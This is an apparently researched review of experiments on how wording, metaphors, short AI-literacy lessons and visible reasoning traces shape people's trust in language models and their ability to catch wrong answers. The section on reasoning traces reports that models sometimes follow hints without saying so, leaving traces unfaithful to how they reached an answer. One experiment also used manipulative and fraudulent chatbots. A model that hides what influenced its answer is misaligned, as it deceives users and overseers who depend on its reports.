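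This experiment had about 93 people per group, so it could have missed a modest effect. For example, willingness to follow an application's output averaged 4.51 out of 7 after the technical text and 4.30 after the recipe. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 0.45. Participants also found the technical text harder to understand than the other texts, which may have weakened any effect it had.

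### Expectations before and after use

A metaphor can have different effects before and after people try a system. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues asked people to plan a trip with a chatbot. They told two groups that it was modelled after a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, and two others that it was modelled after a trained professional or a shrewd executive. A fifth group received no metaphor. Human operators secretly played the chatbot without knowing which metaphor each participant had seen.

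Before using the chatbot, people expected it to be easier to work with if its metaphor suggested high competence (an average of 3.10 out of 5) than if it suggested low competence (2.41). After using it, they rated it easier to work with if the metaphor had suggested low competence (4.02) rather than high competence (3.58). They were also more willing to keep using it if the metaphor had suggested low competence. Khadpe and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge a system against their expectations, and the same service exceeded low expectations by more than high ones. In a further study, people who had not tried the system were more drawn to the metaphors that suggested competence.

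*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) found that a flattering description still raised people's ratings of a language model after they had used it. Each of the 162 participants read a page of facts and scores, then worked with one of six models. The page described either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same company. People who read about a stronger model initially rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who read about a weaker one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed.

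Morabito and colleagues varied a model's real ability and its description separately, which comes close to the test of warranted trust that Jacovi and colleagues proposed. The quality of people's work depended on the real model, not the description. But whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their impressions changed, and the quality of their work did not. The ratings covered usefulness, ease of use and intelligence, not trust, but they suggest that people have trouble using their own experience to correct a misleading description.

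The two experiments had conflicting results on whether high expectations benefit a system once people have used it. They used different tasks, descriptions and ratings, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflict. For accounts of model internals, the effect before use is probably more relevant, because people can use a chatbot for months without learning anything that would confirm or contradict what they have read about its internals.

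### Why the results differ

The most plausible explanation is that readers respond mainly to what a description claims. When Hou et al. changed the wording of their articles but kept the substance constant, opinions hardly changed. People did judge a model differently when Chu et al. and Morabito et al. changed claims about how advanced it was. The metaphors used by Khadpe et al., such as "toddler" and "trained professional", also make a claim, because they indicate how much competence to expect.

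To change people's judgement, a claim probably also has to be relevant to it. This would explain why general information about AI did little to increase trust in an imaginary insurance application, and why warnings of catastrophe did not change how much people blamed developers for a chatbot's mistakes. This is still an interpretation, because none of these experiments varied the wording and the claims independently in the same description. The two can also be hard to separate. "The system knows what you want" could be a claim about its abilities, but many readers may take it as an ordinary way of talking about machines.

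The null results also come from single sessions, and Hou and colleagues caution that repeated exposure might have an effect where one reading does not. Participants who read the plain version had also presumably spent years hearing about "artificial intelligence" and chatbots that "hallucinate", so the experiment tested only whether a few more pages of human-like language made a difference. A small effect could still matter across a whole population or among lawmakers.

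Stated attitudes may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students told interviewers that they distrusted AI but relied on it anyway. One said AI was "terrible at math", and the interviews also included a remark that it was the only help available at two in the morning. Inie and colleagues asked which product people would trust, and Hou and colleagues asked for opinions about AI. Neither team recorded whether the wording changed how people used a system's answers.

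Chu and colleagues recorded changes in people's ratings but had no independent answer key to show whether the changes were improvements. None of these experiments measured discrimination, which is how well people can tell when a system deserves trust. They can therefore show that a description raised or lowered people's opinion of a system, but not that it helped people judge the system better.

### The case for caution

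Critics object to human-like language for reasons beyond its effect on trust. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 concerns about treating AI as human, from mistaken beliefs and emotional effects to consequences for institutions. One concern is that ordinary verbs can imply an answer to an unsettled question. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether language models understand anything, so a writer who reports that a model "understood the question" has assumed that they do, perhaps without noticing.

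Inie and colleagues describe a related risk, that people who hear that a system is intelligent in one area will assume it is competent in others, such as ethical judgement. Human-like language could also change people's beliefs about AI without changing how much they trust it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports such an effect from videos that presented models as machines, tools or companions.

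Hou and colleagues found evidence that human-like language did not change how much people blamed the AI, its developer or its user, contrary to critics' argument that such language shifts responsibility from companies to their products. This result is an average, so especially susceptible people, such as children or some older adults, could still be affected. Inie and colleagues found that participants aged 61 to 65 preferred human-like pitches and those over 65 preferred plain ones, but the groups had only 26 and 37 people, so this may well be chance.

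The concern about accuracy is harder to answer with survey results. If the word "understood" implies more than researchers have found, it misdescribes the finding even when readers' trust does not change. Writers therefore have a reason to be careful with human-like words, whatever further experiments show about trust.

Wording that avoids human-like terms can also mislead. One participant in the study by Inie and colleagues said they would trust Cameron with their data "more than any AI", apparently without realising that "automatic pattern matching" referred to AI. Another preferred a legal adviser because they thought it did not use neural networks, but the pitch had only renamed them "weighted networks". In the German experiment, machine-like wording raised trust more reliably than human-like wording. Replacing "the model decided" with technical terms may therefore give a description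 a different kind of unearned authority.

Freire and colleagues recommend describing only the specific capacity a system has demonstrated. For Claude's couplet, a writer could report when the "rabbit" activity appeared and what happened to the rhyme when researchers subtracted that activity. This avoids both "Claude thought ahead" and a string of technical terms, and tells readers how the researchers checked their interpretation. The experiments on wording do not test whether such a description would improve readers' judgement of the model.

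## Does a short lesson on how language models work improve people's judgement?

Rewording an article about AI barely changes readers' opinions, but a lesson gives people facts they can use. Someone who learns that a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word might realise that a fluent answer can still be wrong, and check it. Since late 2024, researchers have tested this idea with videos, a text, a game and a classroom workshop. They recorded what people did with a model's output as well as what they said about it, so the experiments are good evidence of how people handle single answers and requests. But the lessons covered language models in general, not findings about the internals of a particular model, and the researchers never asked people how safe they thought a model was.

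### Three videos about the same technology

Chen and colleagues made three videos, each under five minutes long, for *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction and a passage on how models learn from huge amounts of text. The machine video then explained how a model continues the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the". The model uses clues such as "summer", gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and picks one of the most likely, perhaps "beach". The tool video covered common uses and tips for getting better answers. The companion video compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend. None of the scripts warned viewers that a model's answers can be false.

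In November 2024, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched either one of these videos or no video. They then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. On a seven-point scale, viewers' ratings averaged 2.51 and non-viewers' averaged 2.44, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But viewers were more confident in their ratings (4.95 against 4.47).

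Only the companion video raised the ratings, to 2.76. After the machine and tool videos, they were about the same as without a video. The confidence figures combine all three groups of viewers, including those who had heard that talking to a model is like talking to a friend who "truly cares about you", so at least some of the extra confidence was probably misplaced.

People who watched the machine video, which explained word prediction, felt more positive about language models than people who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48). They were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70), although the video contained no advice on using one. They may have assumed that knowing how a model works meant they knew how to use it.

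Trust in the models' outputs was higher after the tool video (4.77) than after the companion video (4.31), and the other two groups fell in between. So there is no clear evidence that explaining the mechanism raised or lowered trust.

### Vigilance without better discrimination

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people who used chatbots no more than twice a week, and added a task devised by Kim and colleagues. Participants answered eight difficult two-option questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question appeared beside an answer from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right, and half of both the right and the wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, one version gave the correct figure of 7 seconds but later included the claim that food stays in the gullet for around 30.

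The videos barely changed how often people's final answers matched Theta's. The rate was 76% without a video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video. Contradictions had a much larger effect. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the inconsistent ones. The gap was widest after the machine video, at 87% and 57%, and this result was statistically significant.

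Chen and colleagues suggest that presenting models as machines may help people stay vigilant. That fairly describes the result, but noticing a contradiction is different from telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose Theta gives 100 self-contradictory answers, 50 of them right, and each question has only two options, so rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. A reader who accepts 80 answers without regard to which are right will get about 50 questions right, by accepting 40 right answers and rejecting 10 wrong ones. A warier reader who accepts only 60 in the same way will also get about 50 right, by accepting 30 right answers and rejecting 20 wrong ones.

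The results were close to this. Participants as a whole agreed with Theta far less often when its answers were inconsistent, but they got almost the same share of questions right (44.9%, compared with 45.1% when it was consistent). Both figures are worse than guessing. People agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. This may be because the questions had surprising answers. The 57% figure for the machine video combines right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether those viewers rejected the wrong ones in particular.

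The experiment's design may understate the value of vigilance. An answer that contradicts itself must contain at least one false statement, and outside the laboratory its conclusion may well be wrong more than half the time. A sensible response would be to look for another source, but participants had to choose an option. Across all groups, they were still more cautious after inconsistent answers. They were less confident and wrote a follow-up question 43% of the time, compared with 22% after consistent answers. The machine video may therefore have taught a useful habit in an experiment where it could not help them. The habit would not protect people from wrong answers that are consistent.

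### A text that also described ChatGPT's mistakes

Explaining the mechanism may do little unless the lesson also covers how models fail. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a text that covered both. The participants were 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading about how ChatGPT predicts text, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a brief general introduction that described ChatGPT's strengths.

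The pupils then attempted eight maths puzzles, each shown with ChatGPT's solution. Four solutions were right, and four were wrong but plausible at first sight. Pupils could use each solution or reject it and choose from four other answers.

| | Full lesson | Brief introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right advice rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Correct decisions about advice | 57.2% | 62.5% |
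| Discrimination (d′) | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −0.15 | −0.51 |

The first two rows are Puppart and Aru's results, and the others apply the usual formulas to those averages. Pupils who read the full lesson still accepted almost half of the wrong advice. They also rejected nearly twice as much of the right advice as the other group, which was the only statistically significant difference in reliance. Their threshold moved toward rejecting advice. Their discrimination was also lower, but with so few pupils that difference could easily be due to chance.

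The paper's title is more definite than its data justify. Over-reliance was 7 percentage points lower in the lesson group, but the margin of error runs from about 27 points lower to about 13 points higher. Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson made pupils generally averse to ChatGPT's advice, because pupils would then have accepted less of the wrong advice too. General aversion remains plausible, however, since the pupils did accept slightly less of the wrong advice and the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial fall.

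Other results also suggest that rejecting advice is easier than judging it. Pupils who took longer over advice accepted less of it, whether it was right or wrong. Across both groups, pupils rejected wrong advice 69 times but went on to choose the right answer only 22 of those times.

Pupils who read the full lesson felt better informed than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. They did not feel significantly better informed about its limitations, which may mean they already knew it makes mistakes. If so, they learned little from the screenshots that could have changed their decisions.

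Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with more encouraging results. In one, a five-minute text about AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which would mean people got better at telling good advice from bad. In the other, people relied less on a model's wrong advice after reading a short warning that it performed worse on unfamiliar data. Neither experiment used a language model, but they are a reason not to conclude from a study of 36 pupils that short texts never work.

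### Lessons that people practise

Watching or reading may be too passive to change a habit. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a game called LLMimic, in which people play a language model in training. Players predict the next word in a text, imitate sample answers, and then pick which of two answers would score higher with a system that stands in for human preferences. They also see examples of bias, manipulation and emotional appeals. The comparison group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

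The 274 US adults in the final sample then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to extract money for no stated cause, and the third helped them choose a hotel while promoting certain "featured" ones. People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot, though the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 65%.

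Trust in AI fell during both lessons, from 5.13 to 4.70 out of 7 among players and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the comparison group. The size of the drop did not differ significantly between the groups, so the game's effect on persuasion probably did not come from a greater loss of trust. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell because both lessons discussed AI's limitations.

A drop in the number of people persuaded isn't always an improvement. The 42% covers both an honest appeal for charity and an attempt at fraud, and a person who refuses both has become harder to persuade without becoming better at recognising fraud. The amounts paid hint at a more selective effect. Among people who paid, players gave more than the comparison group to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the fraudulent chatbot ($43 against $61). These averages are weak evidence, though, because they leave out everyone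 who refused and few people gave in to the fraudulent chatbot. The lesson also dealt directly with persuasion, so we can't tell from this experiment whether learning how models work made the difference.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson with 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. In a two-hour workshop, 76 of them learned how language models generate text and why they fail. They then practised deciding whether a request to a chatbot contained enough information, judging the reply, and revising the request if necessary. Two days later, they worked on six science problems with a chatbot's help. The other 40 pupils did the same problems without attending the workshop.

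Each problem came with a suggested request. Half of these requests were vague and tended to produce poor replies, but the pupils did not know this. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the vague requests, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. They were also better at recognising which replies were likely to be correct. However, Clerc and colleagues kept no transcripts, so they had to infer the quality of a reply from the quality of the request.

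The workshop pupils' final answers scored slightly higher, averaging 11.38 out of 20 compared with 10.29 for the other group. This is the only experiment described here in which people who had taken a lesson clearly produced better work. The workshop may also have made pupils better at changing a request. When pupils in the other group replaced a good request with their own, they scored about four points lower than when they kept it. Workshop pupils who replaced a good request did not score lower.

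It is less certain that the workshop taught pupils to tell good requests from vague ones. Clerc and colleagues measured this ability with d′, which was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pupils from the workshop also accepted slightly fewer of the good requests (74.4% against 79.2%), so part of the change may have been a general reluctance to use suggestions.

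The comparison was also less reliable than in the other experiments. Whole classes attended or missed the workshop according to their timetables, so one group may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but did not take the test, and if they were weaker than average, their absence would have raised the workshop group's scores. The comparison group had no alternative lesson, so the workshop pupils may have benefited from two hours of adult attention to the subject, regardless of the content.

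### Do people who know more about AI trust it less?

Most people learn about AI over years rather than in a single lesson, and one widely reported result suggests that this knowledge makes them less willing to use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) present seven studies of how AI literacy, which they define as objective knowledge about AI, relates to willingness to use it.

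Six of the studies are correlational. Across 27 countries, for instance, people were more receptive to AI where fewer people had AI skills. Among 234 undergraduates, lower scorers on a knowledge test were more willing to have a chatbot help with their essays. In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to match the US population, lower scorers were more inclined to let AI do tasks such as planning a date. They were also more likely to agree that AI seems magical. Tully and colleagues consider this perception the main reason for the pattern.

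The seventh study randomly assigned its 1,006 participants to consider one of two types of task. Half considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, and half considered tasks such as checking a news outlet's sources. Lower scorers were again more receptive to AI for the first type, but higher scorers were more receptive for the second. This is good evidence that the relationship between AI knowledge and receptivity depends on the task. Because the study did not randomise participants' knowledge of AI, it does not show how teaching lower scorers more about AI would affect them. Tully and colleagues leave that question to future research.

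Tangermann covered the research for Futurism in *The Tech Industry Has a Dirty Secret*, under a headline that people trust AI less the more they learn about it. The headline goes beyond the evidence, because none of the seven studies taught participants about AI, and receptivity isn't the same as trust. In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were slightly more receptive to it even though they thought it less capable and feared it more.

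In the video experiments, the companion video raised people's opinion of language models' cognitive abilities but did not increase their agreement with Theta. People who credited models with more cognitive ability agreed with Theta more often, but such correlations can be misleading because they don't show that raising people's opinion of Theta's abilities would make them rely on it more.

The relationship may also not apply equally to all AI tools. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the one study that asked about past use, in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. Lower scorers were much more likely to have tried image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps. The relationship was weaker for writing assistants such as ChatGPT, and was statistically significant with one set of controls but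 not with another.

Careless answers might explain part of this. Someone who clicked at random would do badly on a knowledge test and also appear to have used several tools that most people have never tried. An attention check at the start of the survey excluded four people, but it would not have caught anyone who lost interest later.

Even if the correlation is sound, the experiments with lessons give little evidence that explaining AI makes people like or trust it less. The machine video described word prediction in plain terms, and its viewers liked language models more than people who watched no video did. In the LLMimic experiment, learning how a model is trained lowered trust no more than learning about the history of AI did. A few minutes of teaching may have different effects from years of study.

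### Which lessons changed attitudes, behaviour and accuracy

| Lesson | Attitudes | Behaviour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine video (Chen and colleagues) | Warmer feelings and more confidence in using models | Less agreement with self-contradictory answers | No sign that rejecting those answers helped |
| Text on ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | Pupils felt better informed | More rejection of right advice | No improvement, and possibly a decline |
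| Role-playing game (Fan and colleagues) | People felt more knowledgeable, and trust fell no more than in the comparison group | Less persuasion by chatbots, with honest and dishonest requests combined | No right or wrong answers to score |
| Two-hour workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | Little change | More follow-up questions and fewer vague requests | Slightly better final answers |

Feeling better informed was a poor guide to whether a lesson had worked. Readers of the text about ChatGPT felt they had learned something but were no better at judging ChatGPT's advice. After the workshop, pupils behaved differently, although their answers to questions about AI hardly changed. Their views of AI and of their own thinking skills were also almost unrelated to their scores on the science problems. Judging the lessons only by whether people said they understood AI better would have favoured the text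 over the more effective workshop.

The workshop was the most successful of the four, perhaps because pupils practised. But it was also much longer than the others, involved younger pupils and had the weakest comparison group. Researchers could isolate the effect of practice by randomly assigning pupils to two hours of explanation or two hours of exercises.

Another reason explaining the mechanism alone might not improve accuracy is that a language model predicts the next word both when it is right and when it is wrong. Knowing this can only make people more or less accepting of answers in general. To tell which answers to reject, they need a sign that differs between good and bad ones. The workshop taught pupils to look for one by checking whether a request contained the information the chatbot needed. The warning about unfamiliar data in the earlier experiment also told people where to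 expect errors. To help people judge individual answers, an explanation of a model's internals would similarly have to point to something that is different when the model is wrong.

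## Do visible reasoning steps help people catch a model's errors?

If a model's reasoning trace shows the mistake that led to a wrong answer, someone who reads the steps could find the mistake and reject the answer. Six experiments published between October 2025 and September 2026 tested this idea or a similar one. They suggest that people can find many errors in steps they can check, such as school arithmetic. In the one experiment that used problems too hard for most participants to check, people who saw a trace accepted more right answers but rejected no more wrong ones.

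Like the experiments with lessons, these experiments did not measure how safe people thought a model was. They are also only indirect evidence about explanations of internals, because a trace is text the model generates.

### Traces, summaries and justifications

Users may see three kinds of text beside an answer. A raw trace is everything the model wrote before answering, and models such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b expose it. The largest companies appear to show a summary, which condenses the trace. A justification is written after the answer to defend it.

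Materials from the study by Palod and colleagues show how much a reasoning trace, a summary and a justification can differ. For one calculus problem, R1's trace went through a symmetry rule twice, worked out an integral step by step, and ended by considering how to format the answer. A second model's summary replaced the working for the integral with the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations", which left readers no working to check for that part. A third model wrote the justification from only the problem and R1's answer. It was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

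None of these texts shows R1's computation directly. The justification was connected to that computation only through the answer. The summary could omit parts of the trace, and it also lacked anything missing from the trace itself. The trace comes closest, because R1 wrote it first and could draw on it when answering, but it does not record how R1 computed each of its words.

Researchers can test a trace's faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Palod and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, as evidence that traces are sometimes unfaithful. They also cite research in which models reached right answers after intermediate text that made no sense to a reader, and in which a trace's correctness was only loosely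 related to the answer's. In another experiment they cite, people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones.

An unfaithful trace can still be useful. A valid proof establishes its conclusion no matter what computation produced it, so a reader who can follow every step has good reason to accept the answer. For readers trying to catch wrong answers, a bigger problem than unfaithfulness is that a trace can look sound when the answer is wrong or contain errors when the answer is right. Faithfulness matters more when the question is about the model itself, such as whether a reason missing from the trace influenced its recommendation of a product.

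### Problems too hard to check

Palod and colleagues studied how explanations affect people who cannot verify an answer. They recruited high school graduates, who knew some science but would struggle with problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged whether R1's answers to eight of these problems in maths, physics and chemistry were correct. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and each correct judgement earned a $0.25 bonus.

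The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the raw trace, a summary of it, a one-sided justification, or a text that argued for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Answers judged correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements | Discrimination (d′) |
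|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| Raw trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% | 0.39 |
| One-sided justification | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The last column is calculated from the two acceptance rates using the usual formula, and the other figures are the researchers' own. Their main text and appendix give slightly different rates of correct judgements. The table uses the appendix figures because they match the acceptance rates.

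In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted many more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. Their estimated ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was the highest of any group. These results do not fit well with the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided justifications persuade people to accept answers "regardless of their correctness". The conclusion fits the one-sided justification somewhat better, because that justification raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, though it raised acceptance of right answers by about 14.

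The paper also states that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Its own table shows the reverse, with every kind of explanation lowering false trust. The researchers attribute the answer-only group's high rate to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is probably true, but it is no reason to disregard the group. Guessing would give a false trust rate of about 50%, and the answer-only group did little better.

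The sample is too small to settle the question, since each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The plausible effect of the trace ranges from 2 to 28 percentage points more right answers accepted, and from 14 points fewer to 14 points more wrong answers accepted. These ranges treat every judgement as independent, but each person made eight, so the real ranges are probably wider. A sizeable persuasive effect is therefore still possible, and Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with general-knowledge questions in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

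Their statistical tests don't resolve this, because they compared each of the other groups with the group that saw arguments for and against, and never compared the trace with the answer alone. Two of the tests on people's judgements were significant. Compared with people who saw both sides, people who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of judging it correctly, and people who saw a one-sided justification had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the 15 comparisons in the analysis. There was no sign of a difference in correct judgements between people who saw the trace and people who saw both sides.

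The two-sided text is still the most promising format for catching errors, since people who saw it rejected 53% of the wrong answers, compared with 46% when answers were shown alone. They also accepted more of the right answers. The summary improved both rates by a smaller margin, although Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided text as the only format that did so. It is unclear how the two-sided text would help. In the published example, R1's answer was right, and the case against it listed slips that someone might have made, such as mishandling a substitution. Readers may be able to tell a forced objection from a real one, but the experiment did not test this.

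People were poor judges of what helped them. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided justification had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the raw trace. But a different model wrote the justification with no information about how R1 reached its answer, so the justification was plausible without being faithful to R1's reasoning.

People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they did not. The published percentages imply that about 55% of the answers were right in the first case and about 44% in the second. People therefore relied heavily on whether the trace seemed helpful, though this was only a weak sign that the answer was right. This may explain why the trace helped at all and why it did not help more.

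### Confidence without better scores

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in which 559 people answered ten multiple-choice logic questions themselves with a chatbot's help. The questions were in the style of the LSAT, the US law school admission test. One group saw only the model's answers, another saw a short summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw a full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to reveal the answer. The models got five of the ten questions right in every condition.

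The researchers had predicted that both kinds of trace would improve people's scores, and neither did.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Questions people thought they had answered correctly | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Enjoyment and interest (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

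All three groups substantially overestimated their scores. People who saw full traces did worst but estimated their scores about as high as the other groups did, so they overestimated the most. They also rated the workload about the same as the other groups did.

The length of the traces may not be solely to blame, because the groups also used different models. GPT-5 does not show its full traces, so Fernandes and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b for the full-trace group. They chose questions on which the two models performed equally well, but one model may still have been more persuasive or confusing than the other. The button was another difference, although the researchers intended it to encourage people to think for themselves before seeing the answer.

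The comparison between summaries and answers alone avoids these problems, because GPT-5 produced both. It is also more relevant to users of the largest companies' chatbots. Summaries raised trust in the AI by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and left people's scores essentially unchanged. The AI was right equally often in both groups, so the added trust did not reflect better answers from the AI.

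Fernandes and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each answer they gave. Confidence was only about 5 to 7 points higher on a 100-point scale when people were right than when they were wrong, and neither kind of trace changed this gap significantly. The gap measures how well people judged their own answers, while Palod and colleagues' results show how well people told the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The two are related in practice, because someone who takes an answer from a chatbot has to judge that answer to know how well they are doing.

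The researchers then examined why traces were associated with overestimation. Both kinds of trace raised trust and enjoyment, but when the analysis included both ratings, only enjoyment predicted how much people overestimated their scores. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that fluent text is pleasant to read and that people mistake that pleasure for good performance. This is plausible but far from established, because trust and enjoyment were closely correlated, and trust did predict overestimation when analysed alone. The researchers also did not vary enjoyment independently, so people may have enjoyed the task more because they believed they were doing well.

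Participants' descriptions of how they used the chatbot suggest another reason for the low scores. In the full-trace group, 35% said they mainly took their answers from the model, and only 21% said they worked out an answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning. In the summary group, the figures were 27.5% and 28.6%. One person in the full-trace group asked the model to "dumb it down", in effect asking for the kind of summary the other group received automatically.

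The apparent conflict with Palod and colleagues' results may therefore come from the different tasks. Their participants could rarely solve the problems, so even a weak clue from a trace was better than guessing. Fernandes and colleagues' participants could do better than the model by thinking for themselves, and a long trace may have replaced that thinking. The conflict could equally come from the use of different models for the full traces or the small size of Palod and colleagues' experiment.

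### Flaws in the steps

Spotting a flawed step is one way to spot a wrong answer, though the two are not the same. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether 800 people could spot flawed steps. Each person judged one case, which included an image, a short description of a social situation, and a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and edited the rest to omit a necessary step, contradict itself, or mention something that was not in the image or description. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

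| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing a step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invents a detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People often noticed bad reasoning, and it lowered their trust. This comes close to the test of warranted trust that Jacovi and colleagues proposed. But the question about errors prompted people to look for them, and ordinary users get no such prompt. Confident wording also made people less likely to report an error.

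People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much (3.12) as those who saw intact reasoning, while people who reported one trusted it much less (1.99). Missing the error may have preserved their trust. People who disliked a verdict may also have looked harder for faults in the reasoning, or reported an error only because they disagreed. Moral verdicts have no agreed correct answers, so we can't tell how often the scepticism was justified.

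The most worrying result is how rarely readers noticed missing steps. Omissions were the most common type of error in the unedited explanations from six models that Park and colleagues examined. Some omissions are harmless, since people also leave out steps that seem obvious. But an unfaithful trace often misleads by omission, as when a model follows a hint without mentioning it. If readers have trouble noticing a missing step in an argument about a picture they can see, they have little chance of noticing that a trace has left out a cause they never knew about.

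A smaller experiment shows that people can also react to flawed steps when the answer is right. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people factual questions, each with a model's answer and either sound or flawed reasoning. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. In the flawed version, the model placed Miami in California but still correctly answered no. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of answers with flawed reasoning. It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared with the answer, after a delay, or only when people pressed a button.

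In the Miami example, a person who rejected the answer was wrong to do so, so the lower figure isn't evidence of successful error detection. It is still reasonable to trust a system less after it puts Miami in California. Many participants told Sun and colleagues that they used the steps to check the model's logic, and some noticed when the steps conflicted with the answer. But the experiment can't show whether reading the steps would help people catch a wrong answer. It also had no group that received answers without reasoning, so it doesn't support the researchers' remark that flawed reasoning lowered trust more than showing none.

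### Steps that readers can check

People did best with short problems they could work through themselves. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through university class announcements and gave them arithmetic problems, logic puzzles or factual questions. GPT-5 had solved each problem in six formats, usually in about four steps, and the researchers inserted a single error into some of the solutions. Participants had to say whether there was an error and which step contained it.

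| Format | Errors located | False alarms on correct solutions | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Most common of several solutions | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

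Lim and colleagues emphasise, on thin evidence, that people preferred formats that served them less well. Thirteen people preferred the plan and eleven preferred plain steps. Each person saw each format only once in this task, so the false alarm rates may represent as few as two false alarms for plain steps and five for the series of smaller problems. The formats differed more in how often people located the errors, but the researchers report no significance tests, and a planted error may have been easier to see in one format than in another.

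The high success rate with plain steps is informative even if the ranking is not. Participants had everything they needed to redo a sum or compare a statement with the problem. The planted errors were also all wrong calculations or false premises, which Park and colleagues' results suggest are easier to see than missing steps.

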